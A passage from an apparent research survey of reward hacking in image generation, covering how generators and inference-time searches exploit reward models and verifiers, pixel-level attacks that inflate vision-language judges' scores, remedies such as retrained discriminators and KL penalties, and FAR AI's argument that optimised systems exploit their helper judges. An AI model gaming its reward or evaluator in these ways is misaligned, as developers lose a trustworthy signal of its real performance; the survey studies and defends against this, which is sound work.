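| No judge, supervised training only | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| Frozen HPSv3, gradients | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.425 |
| Frozen HPSv3, scores only | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.450 |
| Own frozen model, gradients, 50 steps | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 | 3.341 |
| Own frozen model, scores only, 50 steps | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 | 3.229 |
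| Retrained discriminator, gradients, 400 steps | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |
| Retrained discriminator, scores only, 400 steps | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.444 |

With HPSv3 as the judge, using only its scores worked better on all four measures than using its gradients, which fits the claim. Ma, Li and colleagues say that using the gradients made results on the UniGen and DPG benchmarks "degrade significantly". That is true relative to their own method, but both results are slightly better than those from supervised training alone.

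The researchers' own frozen reward model gave the opposite result. After 50 steps, training the generator with the reward model's gradients had improved every measure over supervised training, while training with its scores alone had worsened every measure. By 400 steps, the gradient-trained generator had lost most of its gains, and its UnifiedReward score had dropped to 3.256.

With the retrained discriminator, the score-only run was ahead at 400 steps but collapsed after about 450. The gradient run kept improving to 2,000 steps and reached 3.476 on UnifiedReward. Its steps were also faster, at 53 seconds each compared with 92 for the score-only run.

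The claim therefore holds for one judge out of three, and none of these measures involved people. Hiding the gradient is not a sufficient defence. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people compare Flow-GRPO's images with those of its starting model, Stable Diffusion 3. People judged image quality to be lower after score-only training on PickScore, and both quality and aesthetics to be worse after training on text recognition.

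### What Janus-Pro learned from each reward

Hong and colleagues studied score-only training in more detail. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images as a sequence of discrete codes, with four rewards: HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a language model that scores how well an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the measures for the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

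Each run mostly improved on measures related to its own reward. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two broader measures did not improve consistently in any run.

Training with HPS produced images with vivid, oversaturated colours, and training with the detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on one object. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) similarly reports that GenEval, a reward that uses an object detector, tends to favour simple images that the detector recognises easily.

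Distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head, appeared under all four rewards. To see whether reward models notice such structural artefacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one image to contain artefacts and the other to be free of them. The accuracy column counts a tie as half right:

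| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Image with artefacts scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
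| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The accuracies combine two kinds of failure: giving both images equal scores and preferring the image with artefacts. Grounding DINO gave most pairs equal scores, but when it did distinguish between them it was right 46 times out of 59. Training on it would therefore do little to discourage artefacts, but would not strongly encourage them. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA scored the image with artefacts higher more often than not, so training on them could encourage artefacts.

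Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward. They show an existing vision-language model an image, ask whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as the reward. They left the model's weights unchanged and automatically optimised the prompt on about 200 labelled images. The 80% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the test pairs contain the same kind of image as the labelled set.

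The language model GPT-4o scored the realism of images from the one-billion-weight version of Janus-Pro at 0.36 before this training, 0.45 after training on HPS alone, and 0.58 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward together. But in the seven-billion-weight version, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on both rewards raised it to 0.66. In both versions, the aesthetic score was lower with ArtifactReward than with HPS alone, probably because the colours were less exaggerated.

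### Perturbations, biases and collapse

The saturated colours and simple scenes are visible features that the reward models score highly, so they count as biases. Clark and colleagues gave an especially clear example, using an ImageNet classifier as the reward. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse but rewarded it when a ResNet-50 classified the picture as a cat. The generator added cat-like textures and mostly kept the original animal's shape. Although the optimiser had full access to the classifier's gradients, it exploited the classifier's preference for texture through visible changes rather than hidden, meaningless noise.

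A reward can fail in this way even when no neural network computes it. Clark and colleagues also rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEG files, which can be measured exactly. Too much training filled the pictures with fine texture and produced an octopus with more than eight arms. A more robust scoring model wouldn't have helped, because the score was already accurate and the problem was rewarding incompressibility.

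Structural artefacts are harder to categorise. People see them easily, so they aren't adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. The main problem with detectors and ORM is that they are insensitive to these artefacts, while the aesthetic predictor may be biased towards some other feature that often accompanies them.

The best candidate for an adversarial perturbation comes from Ma, Li and colleagues, who trained a generator using gradients from HPSv3. Its images had unnatural high-frequency patterns, as well as oversaturated colours, which suggest a bias in the reward model. One could test which of these raised the score by slightly blurring or shifting the images and scoring them again. A gain from the fine patterns should largely disappear, while a gain from the strong colours should remain.

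Clark and colleagues also used "reward hacking" to describe a generator that ended up making nearly the same high-scoring image every time. They took this collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward and tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units, but the collapse still happened. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that even a perfect reward would lead to collapse. The average reward can never exceed the highest reward of any single image, and a generator reaches that maximum by making only the top-scoring image. Randomly switching off units creates another reward function with its own maximum. Selection and guidance cause the same loss of diversity.

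### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the generator on the reward model. They suggest that a reward is least reliable where it is "sharp", meaning a tiny change to the image changes the score a lot. They cite Kawar and colleagues' robust guidance classifier as evidence that robustness helps, but consider it impractical to train an equally robust model of human preferences. Their method instead changes how an existing model is used, as randomised smoothing does.

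They replace each image's reward with the worst reward in a small neighbourhood around it:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

Finding the exact minimum would take a search, so they use one step. Over a short distance the reward is nearly linear, and it falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|},\qquad \tilde r(x)\approx r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

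The new reward is roughly the old one minus a penalty for steepness, which is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Suppose that $\rho=0.01$, one image scores 0.300 with a gradient of length 3, and another scores 0.290 with a gradient of length 1. Their new scores are 0.270 and 0.280, so the second image now ranks higher.

Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights. Each training step works as follows:

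1. Generate an image and compute the small change $\delta$ that most lowers its reward.
2. Compute a small change to the generator's weights that also lowers the reward.
3. Generate the image with the changed weights, add $\delta$, and score the result.
4. Use the gradient of that score to update the original weights.

To test their explanation, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with a version of DRaFT. During training, they measured sharpness as the average drop from $r(x)$ to the lowest nearby reward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so images tended to score worse on these stand-ins for human preference when the training reward was sharper. But these correlations don't show that sharpness causes the lower scores, because the measurements come from successive stages of training, and two quantities that both drift during a run can correlate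 even if neither affects the other.

The method improved all four gradient-based training procedures in their main test. The fourth, DRTune, passes gradients through a spread of denoising steps instead of only the last few. The figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, before and after adding the method:

| Training procedure | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
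| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

(For DRTune with flattening, the paper's main table lists an ImageReward of 1.452, but its text and ablation results both give 0.903.)

The improvement on reward models that played no part in training is encouraging, but HPSv2.1, a version of the training reward, also rose in every row. If flattening had only blocked exploits, that score should have stayed level or fallen. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from better optimisation, especially with AlignProp, which had barely improved the training reward without the method. In three of the four procedures, changing only the weights also raised HPSv2.1 more than changing only the image, although the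 image change corresponds most directly to an adversarial attack.

The neighbourhood is also extremely small. Taken literally, a norm of 0.01 spread evenly over a 512-by-512 colour image changes each value by about 0.003 of a brightness level. A neighbourhood this small can expose only very steep parts of the reward and offers no protection against larger perturbations. It also can't remove a preference for saturated colours, because that preference can be smooth.

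Gains were smaller on newer generators. With ReFL, flattening raised HPSv2.1 from 31.22 to 31.43 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 30.16 to 30.32 on FLUX. The evaluation relies mostly on other reward models, and one of them, PickScore, started from the same network as the reward model used in training. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human annotators, but they describe it as supporting evidence and too small for definitive conclusions.

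### Retraining the reward model

Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, changes the reward model whenever the generator appears to have exploited it. They noticed that existing reward models often gave high-quality reference images low scores. During score-only training, they therefore compare the average reward of generated images with that of the references. If the generated images score higher, they take this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain the reward model $R_\phi$ to lower

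$$-\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log(1-R_\phi(x_g))\big]$$

where $x_r$ are reference images and $x_g$ generated ones. This is a GAN's discriminator loss, but training starts from PickScore and changes only the last two layers of its image network. Because the rule uses averages, it can miss a minority of images with inflated scores.

The generator was Stable Diffusion 3, and another generator, Qwen-Image, made the references. Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82 and well above the starting model's 21.70. Twelve raters compared the images, with 100 prompts for each reward:

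| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Question | Adv-GRPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text recognition | Flow-GRPO, text recognition | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| DINO | Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

People clearly preferred one of two generators with nearly the same PickScore. However, the text-recognition result did not come from retraining the reward, which is a fixed rule and can't be trained as a discriminator. Mao and colleagues kept that rule and added a reward for similarity to the reference images, measured with CLIP.

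Some bias remained after retraining, and with PickScore as the starting reward, image quality still tended to be worse than the original generator's. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with DINO, a network that learns general image features without labels. They froze DINO and trained only a small classifier on top of it. In the human comparison, the resulting generator did better than Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics, quality and prompt match.

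The reference images also gave Adv-GRPO information that Flow-GRPO didn't have. To check how much this mattered, Mao and colleagues compared the DINO version with a model given ordinary supervised training on reference images. People preferred the DINO version more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality, so imitating those images doesn't fully explain the result.

Ma, Li and colleagues compared a frozen reward model and a retrained discriminator more closely. Both had the same architecture and were trained on the same references, though with somewhat different losses. After 400 gradient steps, the generator trained against the frozen model scored 57.97 on UniGen and 8.90 on HPSv3, while the one trained against the retrained discriminator scored 62.17 and 10.82. The frozen model's rewards kept rising while the other measures declined, so retraining seems to have prevented much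 of the exploitation.

A retrained discriminator may still be open to exploitation. When Ma, Li and colleagues built one on DINOv3, a newer version of DINO, the gradient route scored 60.65 on UniGen and 10.28 on HPSv3, the lowest values among the three discriminators they tried. They suggest this is because DINOv3 doesn't take the prompt as input and because its smaller capacity makes its gradients easier to exploit. The score-only route reached 64.23 and 11.30 with the same network, so the missing prompt can't be the whole explanation. Exploitable gradients remain a plausible cause, but the study didn't measure exploitation directly. Whatever the reason, their score-only run collapsed after 450 steps, so continual retraining doesn't guarantee stability.

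In the 2014 retraining tests, new searches eventually fooled the fifteenth MNIST network. Defending the reward model is somewhat easier in generator training, because the developer can stop once the images are good and never has to face a new attacker. But the retrained reward model learns to recognise images that resemble the reference images, so the generator also picks up any biases in the reference images.

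### Adding rewards and limiting drift

Adding several rewards helps when their errors differ, because a picture that exploits one model must also score well on the others. It helps less if the models share a weakness, as the artefacts under HPS and Grounding DINO show, or if one reward is easier to raise than the rest. When Mao and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on PickScore and text recognition together, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 but PickScore fell from 21.70 to 21.60. The 2014 ensemble of three classifiers had a similar limit because a search against their average fooled all three.

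Ba and colleagues showed that training on a weaker reward can lower the other scores. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. They attribute this to the loss $C-\sum_k w_kR_k$, which uses the same target $C$ for every prompt even though some prompts allow much higher rewards than others. However, the constant $C$ has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing the reward up even when a prompt's images are already about as good as they can be.

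Their method provides such a stopping point. For each prompt, they generate 50 images with the original model and keep those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images towards that frontier. They also use GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse, so that they can drop an unreliable reward and return to an earlier version of the generator. Once only the stronger rewards remain, training can extend the frontier.

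Ba and colleagues count an image as a success if it beats the original model's on all four of their rewards. Training on HPS alone beat the original model on HPS for 88.3% of prompts, but on all four rewards for only 8.0%. The best of their four weighted sums reached 13.4% on all four, and the frontier method reached 17.1%. Ten annotators preferred the frontier method to that weighted sum 80% of the time, but to training on HP alone only 61%. This suggests, indirectly, that one good reward model can be better than a sum that includes weak ones.

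A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the trained generator may drift from the original. For a generator flexible enough to reach the optimum, a penalty of strength $\beta$ leads to

$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original distribution. If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, this becomes $p_0(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$, the same distribution that classifier guidance aims for with a scale of $1/\beta$. The penalty therefore acts like the generator's pull during guidance. It suppresses patterns that the original generator would almost never produce, but does little against saturated colours, which that generator already produces often. Its strength is also hard to set. An error that adds 1 to the reward makes an image about 7 times as likely at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$.

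In Mao and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84, so the penalty had removed most of the gain along with the exploitation. Clark and colleagues trained without a penalty and then shrank the added LoRA weights, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original. At a given HPSv2 score, this preserved PickScore better than a KL penalty or early stopping. Ma, Li and colleagues used the KL measure to leave out individual images that had drifted unusually far from the original generator. Their score-only training then ran for 800 steps without collapsing.

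Developers can also combine these remedies. When Ma, Li and colleagues added their retrained discriminator to gradient training on HPSv3, the HPSv3 score rose from 12.21 to 12.94 and UniGen from 58.50 to 60.88. The oversaturation and high-frequency patterns were also much weaker. But training with the discriminator alone had produced a UniGen score of 62.17, so adding HPSv3 still made the generator somewhat less accurate at following prompts.

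## 2025 to 2026: searching for images that a verifier scores highly

A developer can also raise a score without changing the generator's weights, by using more computation for each image. In inference-time search, the generator makes many candidates for one prompt, and a verifier's scores determine which to keep or develop further. One request may take hundreds of generations, and each is another chance for the verifier to score an image wrongly.

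### Searching among noises and denoising paths

Some starting noises lead a diffusion model to better images than others. Ma and colleagues described three ways to look for them. The simplest, random search or best-of-N, keeps the highest-scoring of N independently generated images. Zero-order search improves a single noise gradually:

1. Start from a random noise.
2. Draw several other noises at a fixed, small distance from it.
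3. Generate an image from each and score the images.
4. Make the best noise the new starting point and repeat.

The name means that the procedure uses scores but no gradients.

Search over paths selects among partly denoised images. It removes part of the noise from several starting points, makes copies of each resulting image and adds different noise to each copy. It then removes slightly more noise than it added, scores the clean image that the generator predicts from each copy, and keeps the best few. It repeats the process from the copying step until the images are finished.

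### Verifier hacking on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues first saw verifier hacking when they used random search on a class-conditional ImageNet generator, with classifiers based on CLIP and DINO as verifiers. As the number of candidates grew, precision and the Inception Score kept rising but recall fell, and beyond a certain point FID got worse. They thought the selected images were overfitting to the classifiers' biases and losing variety, and that the loss of variety worsened FID more.

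Zero-order search and search over paths reduced the problem, because each image stays fairly close to its own random starting point. When the researchers let zero-order search take larger steps, FID began to worsen again. They also tried FID itself as the verifier, repeatedly adding whichever batch of candidates brought the whole set closest to ImageNet's statistics. This improved FID, but it was mainly a proof of concept, since developers don't usually know how others will evaluate their images.

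None of this requires an adversarial perturbation, and random search is very unlikely to find one. In the earlier linear example, following the gradient raised a probability from 10% to 93%. Trying 5,000 random patterns of the same size and keeping the best would typically raise it to only about 10.4%. As in score-only training, selection acts mostly on visible differences such as colour and composition. Zero-order search is less limited in principle, because it can add up many small improvements.

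### What each verifier does to the other scores

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used the 12-billion-weight generator FLUX.1-dev and three scoring models that developers also use as reward models. A fourth verifier, the ensemble, ranked the candidates separately by each of the three scores and chose the one with the best average rank. These are the results of random search with 96 candidates for each of 200 prompts. In the last column, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the images on five qualities, including visual quality and accuracy to the prompt:

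| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for a high aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and vice versa, but only by 2% to 3%. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it can favour a stylish picture of the wrong thing. Gemini's rating rose whichever verifier was used. Ma and colleagues contrast the small losses with the collapse that training on such rewards can cause.

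The ensemble did worse than ImageReward in all six categories of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether images show the requested colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. The researchers attribute this to the aesthetic predictor's influence on the ensemble. Part of ImageReward's lead may also come from errors it shares with the benchmark, which checks colour, shape and texture with a version of BLIP, the model on which ImageReward is built. Shared errors can't explain its lead on spatial relations, which the benchmark checks with an object detector.

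### One false positive in a thousand

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a false positive, meaning a bad image to which the verifier gives the top score. The chance that a pool of $n$ candidates contains at least one is

$$1-0.999^n$$

The chance that the pool contains at least one false positive is 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. If no good image scores as high, the search will select a false positive whenever the pool contains one. A search over a large pool will then usually return a false positive, even though the verifier's error rate hasn't changed.

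Good images can prevent this if they reach the top score often enough. If one candidate in ten is good and also gets the top score, only about 1% of the top-scoring images are false positives, and with ties broken at random, the chance of choosing one stays below 1% however large the pool is. But if the prompt is so hard that only one candidate in 1,000 is good, half of the top-scoring images are false positives. More search helps when good images outnumber bad ones among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when best-of-N keeps improving for language models and when it leads to reward hacking.

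*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested images selected by a verifier against human judgement. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 images for each of 398 prompts. The verifier was a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It was asked whether each image showed the prompt, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" was selected for each prompt.

People judged 70.4% of the selected images correct. A second vision-language model, from a different family, overestimated this share at 77.1%, while a judge based on an object detector underestimated it at 59.5%.

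The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the selected images that people had called wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning, where no verifier had chosen among candidates. Bhatnagar argues that a wrong image is selected only if it looks right to the first vision-language model, so its faults tend to be ones that such models miss. The two groups of wrong images came from differently trained generators, so selection may not account for the whole difference. Still, two more vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, also accepted wrong selections in this way. Using another vision-language model to check the first one's choices is therefore a weak safeguard.

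The verifier also failed to select correct images when they were available. When an image had to satisfy both automatic judges to count as correct, 75.6% of the prompts had at least one correct image among the 16, but the verifier chose a correct one for only 58.8%. Doubling the pool to 32 raised the verifier's figure to just 60.3%. Most of the wrong selections were on hard prompts. People judged the selected image correct for 37.8% of the 156 hard prompts and 91.3% of the rest. For prompts that specified the position of one object relative to another, such as to its left, the pool often contained no correct image, so even a perfect verifier couldn't have selected one.

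### Search that follows the verifier's gradient

A search can find adversarial patterns much more easily when it uses the verifier's gradient. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined gradient steps with selection. Simply following the gradient can produce adversarial samples, so to counter them the method repeatedly added noise to each half-finished image and removed it again, a technique called time travel.

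They showed that when the denoising steps are very small, each repetition without guidance amounts to

$$x\leftarrow x+a\,\nabla\log p(x_t)+b\,\epsilon,\qquad b^2\approx 2a$$

Here $a$ is a small step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. This is Langevin sampling, which, much like the Plug and Play networks, draws samples by following a gradient and adding noise. The gradient term moves the image back towards images that are likely under the generator.

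For example, suppose a feature of the image normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but following the verifier's gradient has pushed it to 9. With $a=0.1$, each repetition multiplies the feature by 0.9 and adds a little noise. Its average value falls to about 3.1 after 10 repetitions and 0.4 after 30, which is well within the normal range.

If the verifier's gradient is still applied during these repetitions, the target distribution is proportional to $p(x)f(x)^\lambda$, where $f$ is the verifier's score and $\lambda$ its weight. Classifier guidance and training with a KL penalty have target distributions of the same form, so time travel likewise does little to counter a bias towards something the generator often produces. The theorem doesn't specify how many repetitions are enough, and in the earlier guidance tests with an ordinary ResNet, two or three repetitions hardly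 improved FID.

Zhang and colleagues also used two verifiers. One classifier supplied the gradient that changed the images, and another was used to choose which candidates to keep. A pattern that fools only the first classifier shouldn't help an image pass the second. They tested this on ImageNet with a generator trained without labels, and used a third classifier to measure how often the final image showed the requested class. With eight candidates, accuracy was 35.8% with one verifier and 49.2% with two, and FID improved from 155.7 to 127.8. Four candidates with two verifiers reached 37.5% accuracy, slightly better than eight with one. The results were averaged over only two classes, and the two verifiers may well have shared some weaknesses because both were vision transformers.

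The same paper makes selection more efficient by stopping unpromising candidates early. In one version, half-finished images with higher scores get more copies in the next round. In another, the sampler works on one image until its score falls below a threshold, then adds noise and tries again from there. On text prompts, this used up to half as much computation as best-of-N for the same result, and it automatically used more on difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers could use images from such a search against verifiers, and developers could use them to train more robust ones.

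A gradient-based search can produce adversarial patterns even if it changes only the starting noise. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined a method that adjusts the noise by following the gradient of PickScore. Over 30 steps, the score rose while unnatural fine patterns appeared in the images, despite a penalty meant to keep the noise statistically normal. The generator was unchanged, but the optimiser can reach starting noises that random sampling would practically never produce.

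Ma and colleagues also tried gradients, passing them from DINO back through the whole sampling process to the starting noise. After each step they rescaled the noise to its usual length. The search improved faster at first but had no clear advantage over zero-order search for the same amount of computation. For ordinary class-conditional generation, avoiding gradients therefore loses little and removes the easiest way to produce an adversarial pattern.

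### Comparing verifiers

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared verifiers on Infinity, a model that builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Each stage adds a set of discrete codes, so a search can keep the best partial images and reuse their early stages. With 390 candidates, this search raised the aesthetic predictor's score from 6.06 to 7.75, while CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor selected an attractive image with no ring, while the other verifiers selected images with the ring but badly drawn hands.

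They also had each verifier choose among 195 images and measured the results with T2I-CompBench's tools. Higher is better in the last three columns:

| Verifier | Time per image | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19 ms | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
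| LLaVA-OneVision | 500 ms | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts, was much better at spatial relations but took 20 times as long as ImageReward. Using CLIPScore or ImageReward to choose among as many as 195 images barely improved spatial relations, so a larger pool can't compensate for a verifier that can't tell left from right.

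Adding more candidates also brings diminishing returns. Riise and colleagues found that the average best score rose with the logarithm of the number of candidates, up to the 500 they tested. Going from 50 to 500 therefore raises the score about as much as going from 5 to 50, but takes ten times as many extra candidates. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), which used a different set-up, the ImageReward score of the selected images rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch and then stayed flat. The images selected with ImageReward also converged on a narrow style whatever the prompt. With verifiers based on the vision-language model Qwen, the selected images kept improving for longer and were more varied.

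Scoring a candidate before its image is finished can reduce the time a vision-language verifier adds. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, trained a verifier on the hidden states of a one-step generator, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute. The verifier can score a candidate after the seventh of the generator's 20 layers, without running the remaining layers or a separate image encoder. Generating and scoring a candidate took 102 milliseconds, compared with 277 with a standard vision-language verifier.

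In about 550 milliseconds, the new verifier chose among four candidate images and reached 78.1% on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions. The standard verifier had time for only two candidates and reached 75.4%. It scored 78.8% when it also had four, so the new verifier's advantage comes from speed rather than accuracy. With three times as long, the new verifier's lead shrank to half a percentage point.

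The new verifier was trained on labels from GenEval's automatic scorer, so testing it on GenEval can't reveal errors that the two share. A verifier that reads the seventh layer also can't detect faults that arise later, when the generator fills in the details. Changing the finished pixels wouldn't affect its score, but a search could still find hidden states that mislead it. The main experiments measured speed and GenEval accuracy and didn't test resistance to attack.

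*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) instead trains vision-language verifiers to notice small mismatches between an image and its description. The model checks altered and repaired examples in a loop, without copying a larger judge's scores. This made it more sensitive to visual detail. The training addresses visible mistakes like those in Bhatnagar's selected images, rather than adversarial changes to pixels.

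### Vision-language verifiers under attack

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested how far small pixel changes can raise the scores of generated images. They used 750 images made by DALL-E 3 and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The scores run from 0 to 100 and show how well the judge thought each image matched its prompt:

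| How the model judges the image | LLaVA-1.5, before → after | Qwen2.5-VL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" to one question (VQAScore) | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| Several yes-or-no questions about details (DSG) | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| Direct numerical rating (VIEScore) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |

Random noise changed the VQAScore averages by less than one point, so the models were vulnerable to the optimised pattern rather than to noise in general. Splitting the prompt into separate questions didn't prevent the attack. LLaVA's direct rating hardly changed under attack, but it also hardly changed when the researchers blurred the images, so it is of little use for choosing between candidates.

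VQAScore works in nearly the same way as Bhatnagar's verifier, since both use the probability of "yes". Ordinary best-of-N is unlikely to find these pixel patterns, but an optimiser that follows such a verifier's gradient uses the same information as the attack. Unlike the attack, it isn't limited to small changes during training.

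## 2022 to 2026: whether an optimised system must exploit its judge

Reward hacking in image generation is one case of a more general problem that researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, described in 2023. They distinguished a main system, which does the work people want done, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. An image generator is a main system, and its reward model or verifier is a helper. When training rewards the main system for a high score from a helper, exploiting the helper's errors becomes part of the objective, even without a human attacker. If the helper is not robust, the main system can therefore end up doing something its developers never wanted.

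### Incentive and ability

The FAR AI researchers rated this risk by the main system's incentive and ability to exploit the helper. They rated training on a learned reward model high for incentive, medium for ability and high for overall risk. Imitation learning gives the system much less incentive, because it only has to match a set of examples, but its performance stays close to that of the people it imitates. A helper used only for testing provides no training signal, but there is still some pressure to exploit it if developers adjust the training until the test result improves, as image researchers do when they choose the guidance scale with the best FID.

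The researchers cited the attacks that keep succeeding against defended image classifiers, and their own work on the board game Go, as evidence that helpers will be exploitable. They had trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions. Go should have been a hard case for an attacker, since KataGo trains specifically to withstand opponents.

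These results show that a determined search can find serious weaknesses in very capable systems, but not that every search will. Best-of-N selection, for example, is very unlikely to find an adversarial pixel pattern, although it can still select images that exploit the verifier through visible features. The claim that an optimised system must exploit its judge is therefore too strong unless it specifies how the optimiser searches and for how long.

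### Correcting the judge and stopping early

One critic replied that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the main system currently produces, not about every possible output. If the system starts to exploit an error, the exploit shows up in the outputs that people review. The reviewers mark it down, and developers retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have been getting better at learning from little feedback.

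The FAR AI side partly accepted this but thought the number of corrections could be enormous. If people had to correct nearly every exploit separately, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the outputs directly. Models had remained vulnerable even after explicit adversarial training, so it was unclear why occasional corrections would do better. Both sides also assumed that the reviewers could recognise an exploit.

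The other reply is that developers can stop before the exploitation gets serious, or keep the trained system close to the original. A FAR AI researcher considered this the main reason training on human feedback might not need a robust reward model. How well it works depends on how much real improvement comes before the damage. Researchers at OpenAI had measured this for language models a year earlier.

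### The over-optimisation law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller models. This let them track both the score being optimised and the "true" reward, meaning the gold model's score.

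They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. With the starting model's reward set to zero, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it.

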